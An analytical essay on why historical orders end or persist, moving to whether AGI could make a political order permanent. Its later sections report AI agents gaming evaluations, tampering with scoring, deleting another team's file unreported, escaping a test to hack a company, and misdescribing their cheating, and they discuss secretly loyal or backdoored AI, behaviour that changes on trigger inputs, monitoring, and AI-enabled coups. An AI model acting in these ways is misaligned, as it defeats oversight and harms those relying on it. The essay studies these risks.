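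Local Christianity then died out west of Egypt, but the Catholic Church kept its scriptures, its priests and the works of Augustine, an African bishop. France ruled Algeria for 132 years from 1830, and Catholic missionaries there hoped to revive Augustine's church. They converted very few Muslims, and most of the million or so European settlers left in 1962. Christians never disappeared from Egypt and are still perhaps a tenth of its population, but they have not regained a majority.

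Conquerors have undone other conversions to Islam. Spain's rulers forced Muslims to accept baptism in the early sixteenth century and expelled about 300,000 of their descendants between 1609 and 1614. The French did not attempt anything like this in Algeria.

### Farming

People in the Middle East began farming more than 11,000 years ago, and farming spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year. Nobody could have known that the change was final, because farming advanced only about 25 kilometres in each generation.

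Some groups did give up farming. The ancestors of the Moriori, the people of the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand, were Polynesian farmers who became hunters and gatherers because their crops would not grow in the cold climate. The whole world can no longer do this. Most estimates put the population just before farming at under 10 million, and it is now more than 8 billion. Even if wild food could support ten times as many people as it did then, almost everyone alive would starve. Groups such as the Hadza of Tanzania still know how to live without farming, so the threat of mass starvation explains the permanence of farming far better than a loss of knowledge does.

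### Legal slavery

In 1858 Abraham Lincoln said he did not suppose that American slavery could end peacefully in less than a hundred years. In 1861 the breakaway southern states adopted a constitution that barred their congress from passing any law against the right to own slaves. Slavery ended in 1865, after a war. The southern states had wrongly treated it as permanent. Lincoln correctly expected it to end, but much later than it did.

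Abolition ended only the legal right to own people, which no recognised state has restored since Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery by law, in 1981. Mauritania did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007, and some Mauritanians still live in hereditary slavery. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people worldwide were in forced labour on an average day in 2021. Islamic State, which no government recognised, openly revived slavery in 2014 and published rules for owning the Yazidi women and girls it had captured in Iraq, but it lost almost all its territory within five years.

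About 190 countries have gone 45 years without legalising slavery again, or roughly 8,500 country-years. If each country had faced a risk of 0.035 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no case would have been exp(−0.00035 × 8,500), or about 5 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. But even a risk of 0.035 per cent would produce six or seven cases in a century across 190 countries. One change could also affect many countries at once, as happened in eastern Europe in 1989. The record is therefore good evidence that any particular country is unlikely to restore slavery soon, but much weaker evidence that no country ever will.

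### Temporary measures that stayed

Some lasting outcomes began as stopgaps. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France, and Parliament abolished it in 1816 and ordered its records destroyed. Sir Robert Peel brought it back in 1842 to close a deficit, intending it to last three years. In 1853 William Gladstone, as chancellor, planned to end it by 1860, but the Crimean War disrupted the plan. He campaigned on abolishing it in the 1874 election and lost.

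The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. It has now lasted 184 years, longer than most of the empires on Arbesman's list. If a government has come to depend on a measure, a legal expiry date is therefore poor evidence that the measure will end.

In August 1945, as Soviet troops entered Korea, two American colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, had about half an hour to choose a line between the zones where Soviet and American forces would accept the Japanese surrender. They chose the 38th parallel, using a National Geographic map. The Allies then planned a trusteeship of up to five years, followed by independence for the whole country. Instead, rival governments took power in 1948 and fought a war from 1950 to 1953, which ended in an armistice that set a boundary close to the original line. The armistice was also meant to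 be temporary, but no peace settlement has followed.

Korea has been divided for 81 years, although it had been a single country for about a thousand years before that. Koreans on both sides share a language, and both governments said for decades that they wanted reunification, until the North dropped that aim at the end of 2023. But reunification would require at least one government to give up power, and a war between them could now be nuclear.

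### Why nobody went back

Only the end of the Cathars clearly depended on the loss of the last carriers. The Inca state, African Christianity and a united Korea all still had carriers, some of whom tried hard to restore them. Losing the carriers may be enough to make an outcome final, but many outcomes last even when carriers survive.

Farming has lasted because everyone would lose too much by giving it up, but that explanation needs changing for the abolition of slavery and the income tax. Some employers would profit from owning their workers, and many taxpayers would gain if the income tax ended. These outcomes last because the people able to block a reversal would lose too much from it. That protection can end when power passes to people who would lose less, as it did in Moscow in 1985.

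Towns can remain on sites that few people would choose if they were starting again, because moving is expensive. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020) describes research by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch on towns that the Romans founded. Britain's towns collapsed after the legions left, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, they were more likely to be in places with good access to rivers or the sea. France's towns never disappeared, and many stayed on worse sites because nobody paid the one-off cost of moving. The British had to build new towns anyway, so it was cheaper for them to choose better sites.

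### Effects that outlast their causes

An event can also have effects that last long after people stop or reverse it. Economists look for such effects by measuring something about many places in the distant past and testing whether it predicts conditions there much later.

Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, examined whether the slave trades still affect African incomes. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 18 million people out of Africa, roughly 12 million of them across the Atlantic. Shipping records show which coast people left from but not where they were captured. To estimate how many came from each modern country, Nunn used sale registers, court papers and other documents that recorded the ethnic origins of about 107,000 enslaved people. He compared the number taken per square kilometre with income per person in 2000 across 52 countries.

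The countries that lost the most people tended to be the poorest. In one of his fuller estimates, which allowed for geography, religion, minerals and the former colonial ruler, income varied with the number of people taken per square kilometre raised to the power of −0.103. A country that lost ten times as many people per square kilometre as another would be about 21 per cent poorer.

Nunn found that the areas that lost the most people to the slave trade had tended to be more densely populated in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity. This suggests that traders did not simply take more people from regions that were already poor. He also used each country's distance from the slave markets to isolate differences in the trade that African poverty could not have caused. This estimate of the effect was larger but less reliable. With geographical controls and all 52 countries, its 95 per cent confidence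 range was unlimited in both directions, though the range excluded zero when he left out islands and North Africa.

Nunn argues that raiding broke up states and turned neighbours against one another. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even members of his family. If Nunn is right, abolition ended the slave trade without undoing much of its damage.

In 2012 Voigtländer and Voth reported in *Persecution Perpetuated* that hatred of Jews had persisted in particular German towns for nearly 600 years. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, many towns murdered their Jewish residents, who were accused of poisoning the wells. The main sample covers 325 places that had Jewish communities in both the medieval and interwar periods and clear evidence of whether such a pogrom took place. Towns with medieval pogroms were about six times as likely as those without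 to attack Jews in the 1920s, and the Nazi share of their vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. They also had more attacks on synagogues in 1938.

The sixfold difference depends on very few attacks. History News Network's *Hate Over the Very Long Term* gives an earlier version of the data, with 18 attacks in the 1920s among 215 towns that had medieval pogroms and one among the 79 that did not. One more attack among the 79 would have cut the ratio from about six to just over three. If the 19 attacks had fallen on towns at random, the chance of one or none among the 79 would have been about 2 per cent.

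The link was much weaker in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, where many newcomers had arrived. This fits the carrier explanation, because in quiet towns the same families stayed and passed on their beliefs. These beliefs could last even where no Jews had lived for centuries. Local customs could also help preserve them. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, for example, celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

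### Spatial noise

The 2 per cent calculation treats each town as an independent case, but neighbouring towns tend to be alike in many ways. The economist Morgan Kelly made this objection to the whole field in 2019, in the first version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for regional trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically fell by more than half.

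Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrate the problem in a new version of the first paper. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square map and gave each town two unrelated random values. Each value varied smoothly across the map, so neighbouring towns had similar values. A standard test that ignores this similarity should mistakenly find a link between the two values about 5 per cent of the time, but it did so in 38 per cent of the simulations.

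They then retested 30 published studies. They added controls for gradual variation across the map and divided each map into a few large blocks, usually four, so that a cluster of similar neighbours no longer counted as many separate pieces of evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The table gives p-values for the two studies above, each being the chance of a link at least as strong as the one found if none exists.

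| Study | Original test | With a simple regional trend | With a flexible trend | With a flexible trend and large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Voigtländer and Voth | 0.012 | 0.012 | Under 0.005 | 0.07 |

The flexible trend removed the remaining likeness between neighbours in Nunn's study but not in the study of German towns, so the fairer figures are probably 0.09 for Nunn and 0.07 for the towns. Both results are weaker than they first appeared, but neither has disappeared. With only four blocks, a real effect has to be very strong to pass the test, so Conley and Kelly do not claim to have disproved anything. They conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

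Voth had answered the 2019 version in 2020, objecting that Kelly tested only the simplest calculation in each paper, before the controls that researchers add to deal with regional differences. In a study linking Protestantism to education in nineteenth-century Prussia, random noise outperformed the real data 56 per cent of the time in the simplest calculation but only 1 per cent of the time in the one with the most controls. The criticism was fair, and the 2024 version uses full controls, though the Prussian result still has a p-value of 0.12 there. Voth also complained that Kelly chose only one of the five measures of antisemitism. That complaint still partly applies, because Conley and Kelly also test one calculation per study.

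*Persistence and Historical Evidence*, by Timothy Guinnane and Philip Hoffman, alleges several statistical and historical errors in the German evidence and in a related study of German clubs and the Nazi vote. Voigtländer and Voth reply that the criticisms apply to small subsets of their results and misrepresent the history of the Weimar Republic, Germany's government from 1919 to 1933.

More recently, Joseph Francis used language models to recode the historical sources and argued that the findings depended on doubtful choices. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) replied in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* that his version changed about 8 per cent of the codings and contained many mistakes, but that most of their results held even with his data. They also compared nearby towns with and without medieval pogroms and still found the link. That comparison addresses the worry about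 regional trends better than the agreement among measures does, since all the measures come from the same towns.

A past event's influence need not be continuous. Voth describes a study of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked during their campaigns against Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century these towns were no more right-wing than others. After the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005, its support rose more in these towns than elsewhere. A researcher who compared votes in 1990 would have concluded that the attacks no longer mattered.

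## Whether AI could remove the causes of reversal

Political orders have ended because people died, changed their minds, plotted or refused to shoot. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could do the work these orders needed people for, which would let an institution pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

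### How such an institution would work

The argument begins with the claim that AI could preserve values better than writing does. Writing preserves rules, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible how their rules apply to technologies they never saw. An AGI could learn a set of values in depth by going through hard cases with the people who held them, and engineers could store the system for later questioning. If engineers ever learn to copy human brains into software, they could also store copies of those people.

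Stored data decays, but digital error correction can repair it. The simplest method keeps several copies and uses the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy of an item has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong before the next check. A majority of three copies would then be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Better codes give the same protection with much less storage, and similar methods protect calculations. All these methods assume that errors occur independently, but a meteor could destroy every copy on one computer at once, so the institution would keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

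Someone must also act on the stored values, and Finnveden and colleagues give that job to aligned AGI systems. An aligned system, in their sense, pursues the institution's goal at least as well as an exceptionally able and motivated person would. It may fail by accident but never works against the institution.

These systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their values. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and an AGI's may be too. For each important decision, an institution worried about value drift could start up unused copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and see whether they agreed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution could also reset its working systems often, and have copies that knew less check copies that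 had learned more. It could keep the copies away from any argument that kept changing their minds. At the extreme, it could stop all new philosophy and technology.

The rest of the argument concerns outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It could run far more loyal AGI systems than there are people and assign one to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they think probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and another decade at those rates would reduce the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year.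 They also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from settling in space beyond its reach.

### Confidence and assumptions

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection but cannot rule out every way values might change. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by standing still. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation, and say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

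These judgements assume that people can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. This may be very hard, but the argument is that lock-in needs only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, their values could differ slightly from their makers', and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive checks because it could ban any competing AI.

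That makes the two main assumptions depend on each other. Alignment is easier for an institution that is already dominant, but one that hopes to become dominant by using AGI needs systems it can trust while its rivals are still racing it. It would have to solve alignment under those harder conditions or win by other means. Failing to solve alignment would not necessarily bring back ordinary politics. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people deploy AGI widely without solving it, the more likely result is that misaligned AI systems rule the world.

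Even if such an institution is feasible, it is unclear whether anyone would want it. "AGI and Lock-In" suggests that leaders might seek stability merely to survive, because AGI could speed up inventions, wars and shifts of power until many of them fell within one lifetime. It treats getting powerful actors to agree as a much bigger obstacle than the cost. MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

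### Soldiers, officials and coups

Rulers have most often been overthrown by insiders. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can desert them. A dictator whose AI systems ran the state and whose drones and robots were completely loyal would no longer need that coalition.

Insiders removed 68 per cent of the dictators in Svolik's count. If AI prevented every such removal and left the other dangers unchanged, a dictator's yearly risk of losing power would fall by about two thirds. Sandberg estimates that a dictator who did not age would reign for about 16 years on average, and the lower risk would lengthen that to about 50. If AI also crushed every uprising and the ruler ignored every public demand for democracy, only the 20 assassinations and 16 foreign removals in the count would remain,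 and the average would be about 135 years. These figures are rough because Svolik and Sandberg counted different rulers. Even 135 years is only about the median life of Taagepera's large states. An institution would have to remove nearly every cause of failure, including the rare ones, to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Automation would also create a new way for regimes to fall. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and so carry out a coup without human support. The head of an AI company could build systems that passed security tests but were secretly loyal to their maker. A few officials or executives could also keep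 exclusive access to AI that surpassed people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

A ruler who already had an automated army would face the same dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse list hidden backdoors, instructions that insiders slip in, and cyberattacks as ways to take one over. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 could not rely on their officers, but an automated force would have obeyed them. With AI, a ruler would not need to keep thousands of officers loyal, but would have to guard the few people and machines that can change the army's instructions. It is unclear which is harder. To protect democracies from coups, Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. A dictator could use the same precautions.

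### Mortal rulers and new generations

AGI could extend a dictator's rule past his death, which would do more than add Sandberg's four years to the average reign. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

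The example has a weakness that Finnveden and colleagues identify in copied brains generally. People want some things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Every member of a Politburo of Stalins would be a man who had killed his colleagues to get to the top. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed AI systems to copies of people.

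A ruler who lived forever could still change his mind. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that some would make theirs permanent. A zealot might choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, or to want to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to. Social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with the moral views of their day.

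He also expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime. Kuran's cascades depend on hidden opposition, so a new dissenter would not start one if nobody else privately opposed the government. Moral change often happens because the young do not simply inherit their parents' views, and designed successors could end this even without a dictator.

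Knowing whether the design had worked would be difficult. A designed subject or soldier might hide its real preferences too, and a system that knew about the tests could behave well in all of them. Finnveden and colleagues raise the case of inputs that are easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. A disloyal system could behave well until it received such an input, so testers who could not produce one would never see it misbehave. They propose supervising a system whenever something unprecedented happens and developing tools that read its internal workings directly. They call it significantly uncertain whether such tools will be good enough.

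### Rivals and inventions

A stronger neighbour can overthrow an order even if everyone at home is loyal to it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a world government, or something similarly expansive, could remove this cause of reversal. They argue that the lack of one so far is weak evidence that one is impossible, because nobody had the technology to run one until recently. Such a government could still split from within, as the Roman Empire did. AI systems in different places might come to disagree if each interpreted the government's values for itself. Finnveden and colleagues therefore lean towards a central interpreter, although that would create a single point of failure.

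MacAskill also describes how an outcome could become permanent without a single winner. If defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage in the past, but only until attackers found ways to overcome them. The advantage would have to last until no important inventions remained to be made, which he calls technological maturity. He thinks settled star systems might be that easy to defend, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them.

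Rivals could also use AGI to hold each other to a treaty, a means Justinian and Khosrow lacked when they made their Eternal Peace. MacAskill suggests that two governments could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty. Each would have to verify the other's systems, which again requires people to be able to interpret an AI's internal workings.

At technological maturity there would be nothing left to invent, so new technology could no longer upset the order. An institution might also ban research before then, but as Japan's shoguns found with guns, a ban on inventions is only safe once there are no outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if one coalition is already dominant and can make as many loyal agents as it likes, new technology is unlikely to help a powerless faction overtake it. They are least certain about hacking, because some attacks might do more harm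 in a very centralised world than in a divided one.

Cheap, perfect storage would help the institution's enemies too. The carriers that brought back Poland and the Jesuits could have worn out, but a defeated movement with the same technology could store its members' values as safely as the victors stored theirs. To prevent a reversal, the institution would have to find and destroy every copy, or make sure nobody ever had the power to use one.

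### How reliable AI agents are now

Today's AI systems are far less loyal than the argument requires. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

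OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Gray Swan recorded 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors*, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

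An agent that cheated in 0.8 per cent of such tasks would have a 45 per cent chance of completing 100 of them without cheating. Majority voting among copies of the agent could greatly reduce the cheating. If each of three copies cheated independently, a majority would cheat about once in 5,200 tasks, and with five copies about once in 200,000. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same faults. If a tenth of the cheating came from a flaw that affected every copy, the majority would still cheat about once in 1,250 tasks, however many copies voted. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random.

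The lock-in argument can hold even if AI agents make honest mistakes, and an agent that takes a shortcut is not plotting against its owner. Some of the 2026 evidence is more worrying. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also reports August research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

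Asking AI systems about their own behavior does not settle the matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on hacking tasks without prompting them to cheat, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute looked for cheating by having another AI model read each system's reasoning and actions. This is a crude version of the supervision in the lock-in argument, and the institute warns that its monitor may have missed cases.

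Reliable systems may still be possible. The argument concerns what a rich institution could build with plenty of time, and the gap between 62.8 and 0.8 per cent suggests that developers can cut cheating a great deal. But a ruler who handed an army over to AI in 2026 would be relying on systems that developers cannot yet stop from cheating on routine work.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The assumption of dominance is also far from true today. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time such models take to match the best closed ones roughly measures how long a leading company can keep an ability to itself. The estimates in the table vary with the test. They come from the research group Epoch AI (its data on the gap and its list *Open-weight models*); the UK institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026);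 *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks; and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| What was compared | Date | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking ability | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
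| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | Undated | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | Undated | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Overall scores, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
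| Overall scores, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The private benchmarks are probably the fairer test, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The figures also compare only released models, so a company that did not release its best system would have a longer lead than they show. Even so, a lead of three to ten months is very short when an order would have to hold off its rivals for centuries.

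A technological lead might matter more once AI did most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. MacAskill expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than the rest in this way. But if followers had similar AI and enough chips, they would speed up too, and the lead in months might shrink.

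Several powers are competing for that lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones whose rankings keep changing. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks America's strategy of building the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

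Wide access to AI makes it harder to monopolize, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But wide access also gives the same models to people who want to seize power. Semafor notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models, so a would-be dictator who could not get help from a leading company might use an open model instead.

### Losing influence without a ruler

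People might also lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow process that no one has to plan, in which AI replaces human workers and then human decisions in the economy, supplies more and more of the culture, and runs a state that no longer needs its citizens' participation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes the paper's description of the result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

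If that happened, many of the historical causes of reversal would no longer apply. A state run by AI would have no dictator who could die and no palace that crowds could storm. Crowds and strikers have often won because a government needed their work, their taxes or the obedience of soldiers who sympathised with them, and an AI-run state would need much less of all three.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how officials might bring this about while acting sensibly at every step. They would hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looked slow, lose the skill to make those decisions, and so have even more reason to delegate. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures are weak evidence about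 timing because they follow from equations he chose and did not fit to any country's history.

The closest thing to real-world evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies chatbot conversations that could leave users less able to act on their own judgement and values. The paper distinguishes this from the permanent, society-wide loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If so, people without good AI would lose out first, and they would still be able to vote, strike and complain.

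In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual AI disaster contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and no serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, possibly long before it could replace them, because they will react to what they think is coming. The record of reversals mostly supports his general point that people resist. Prohibition's supporters, for example, did not expect the public to turn against it. But the people who overturned past orders still had votes, labour or weapons that somebody needed, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that those will lose their value. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether serious opposition would come while it could still succeed.

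Even a large loss of human influence need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet that definition as long as people keep the right to take the decisions back, institutions that can do so, and a replacement for the AI. These are carriers, though the paper does not use that term, and a society could lose them without noticing when the last people who knew how to run things without AI retired. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes further, arguing that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, people who no longer ran their power stations would still be in control if they could reliably get the electricity they wanted.

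## How far past reversals count against AI lock-in

The strongest case against AI lock-in starts from the many times people have announced a new cause of permanence and change came anyway. Many people who called an order permanent had reasons, and most could have said that their case was different. Przeworski and Limongi even had good data, yet rich democracies began to break down within about twenty years of their article.

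One reader of Schliesser's (2023) *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, a blog post criticising MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, lived in Wisconsin and thought that elections there no longer decided who ran the state legislature. This reader could easily believe that bad systems last, but could not accept the "extrapolation to forever". Another reader found it suspicious that society should be malleable today but about to become fixed for millions of years, because that made MacAskill's own generation uniquely important.

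Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened before. If 200 orders have all ended, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of lasting forever. But the rule assumes that the next order resembles the other 200, and people who expect AI lock-in argue that it would not.

### The wash-out objection

A related objection is that later events will eventually wash out the effects of anything we do now. Philosophers raise it mainly against longtermism, the view that we should judge actions chiefly by their effects on the far future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. If the chain of events from an action to a distant benefit has an even chance of breaking in each century, its chance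 of surviving a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million.

Schwitzgebel also considers a case more favourable to his opponents, in which humanity locks in good values within 10,000 years and then has only a 1 per cent chance per million years of losing them. The chance of keeping them for a billion years is still only 0.004 per cent, but the chance of keeping them for a million years is 99 per cent. The calculation is therefore not evidence against lock-in on that shorter timescale. However, he separately doubts whether anyone could bind creative and intelligent descendants to present values at all.

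In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models wash-out by multiplying an action's expected effect *t* years into the far future by exp(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate of events that would leave the world in the same state whatever we had done. Some of these events destroy what an action achieved, and others bring it about without the action. Preventing a tyranny that would have fallen within a century therefore makes a difference for at most a century. Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly because this assumption is unfavorable to longtermism. He also notes that the dangers to humanity that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new ones may replace any that we overcome.

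In his Forethought essay, MacAskill concedes that civilisation has always been in flux but denies that it must remain so. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that long instability can end in permanent stability, but it gives no reason to think that history will go that way. We know that roulette balls stop because people have watched many of them, and friction explains why. Nobody has watched a civilisation settle, so the strength of the analogy depends on MacAskill's list of ways in which AI could remove the causes of change, as friction stops the ball.

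Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect settling, which is that a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state makes entering one eventually certain. With a 0.1 per cent chance each year, the chance of having entered one is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, whereas a society that favours it could need only a few years to make it last indefinitely.

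States have existed for about 5,000 years and, as far as anyone can tell, none has become permanent. If the chance of a permanent state arising had been 0.06 per cent each year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going that long without one. The yearly chance before AI was therefore probably lower than 0.06 per cent, but this record puts no limit on how high it could be afterwards.

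The argument also requires that civilisation never leave the stable state. If "stable" orders still ended at Arbesman's rate of 0.45 per cent a year, and the chance of entering one was 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation would spend only about 18 per cent of its time in such orders, and it would enter a different one each time.

Some people accept the wash-out objection but make an exception for human extinction because they consider it permanent. MacAskill thinks this exception is weaker than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. He also argues that anyone who cannot say which inhabited futures would be better has no long-run reason to fear an AI takeover, because the AI systems would probably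 build a civilisation too. These arguments don't refute the objection, but people who accept it have to give up more of their long-run concerns than they may expect.

### When past failures are evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

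Past reversals are almost no evidence against the belief that an order backed by AGI could last a million years. Many orders ended after someone had called them permanent. Rulers died, soldiers deserted and neighbours invaded, and no AGI existed to prevent this, so we should expect about the same list of reversals whether the belief is true or false. If we start by giving the belief a 20 per cent chance, it should stay at about 20 per cent, however many fallen empires we add to the list.

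Past reversals count more against AI lock-in if their causes would still operate in a world with AGI. Karnofsky names five sources of change that technology might remove: ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, rulers' limited ability to monitor and control a society, natural events, and governments' wish to improve things. He thinks competition between societies is different, because outsiders can attack even a government that has complete control at home.

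The history of large states gives some support to the view that better control is not enough. The large states Taagepera studied did not last longer as communications improved, though we might have expected some gain if weak control had been the main problem. On the other hand, primogeniture made European monarchs safer by removing one cause of instability.

Someone might judge that the evidence as a whole is two-thirds, or only a quarter, as likely if AI lock-in is possible as if it is not. The table shows how each ratio would change three starting beliefs.

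| Chance of lock-in being possible, before the evidence | Equally likely either way | Two-thirds as likely | A quarter as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 14 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

These ratios are judgements, and a quarter seems too low given the evidence. Better communications may have failed to make states last longer because their rivals had them too. A world government would not face this problem because it would have no rivals, but it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to become one.

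Past failures also affect how far we should trust people who predict AI lock-in. If we knew only that some thoughtful people expected it, the poor record of such forecasts would be a strong reason for doubt. Once we can examine their reasons, the record matters less, but it is still a reason to suspect flaws that nobody has noticed. MacAskill claims less than most people who have called an order permanent. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he writes that he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will occur. He gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress driven by AI, will start within ten years.

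### The risk an order would need

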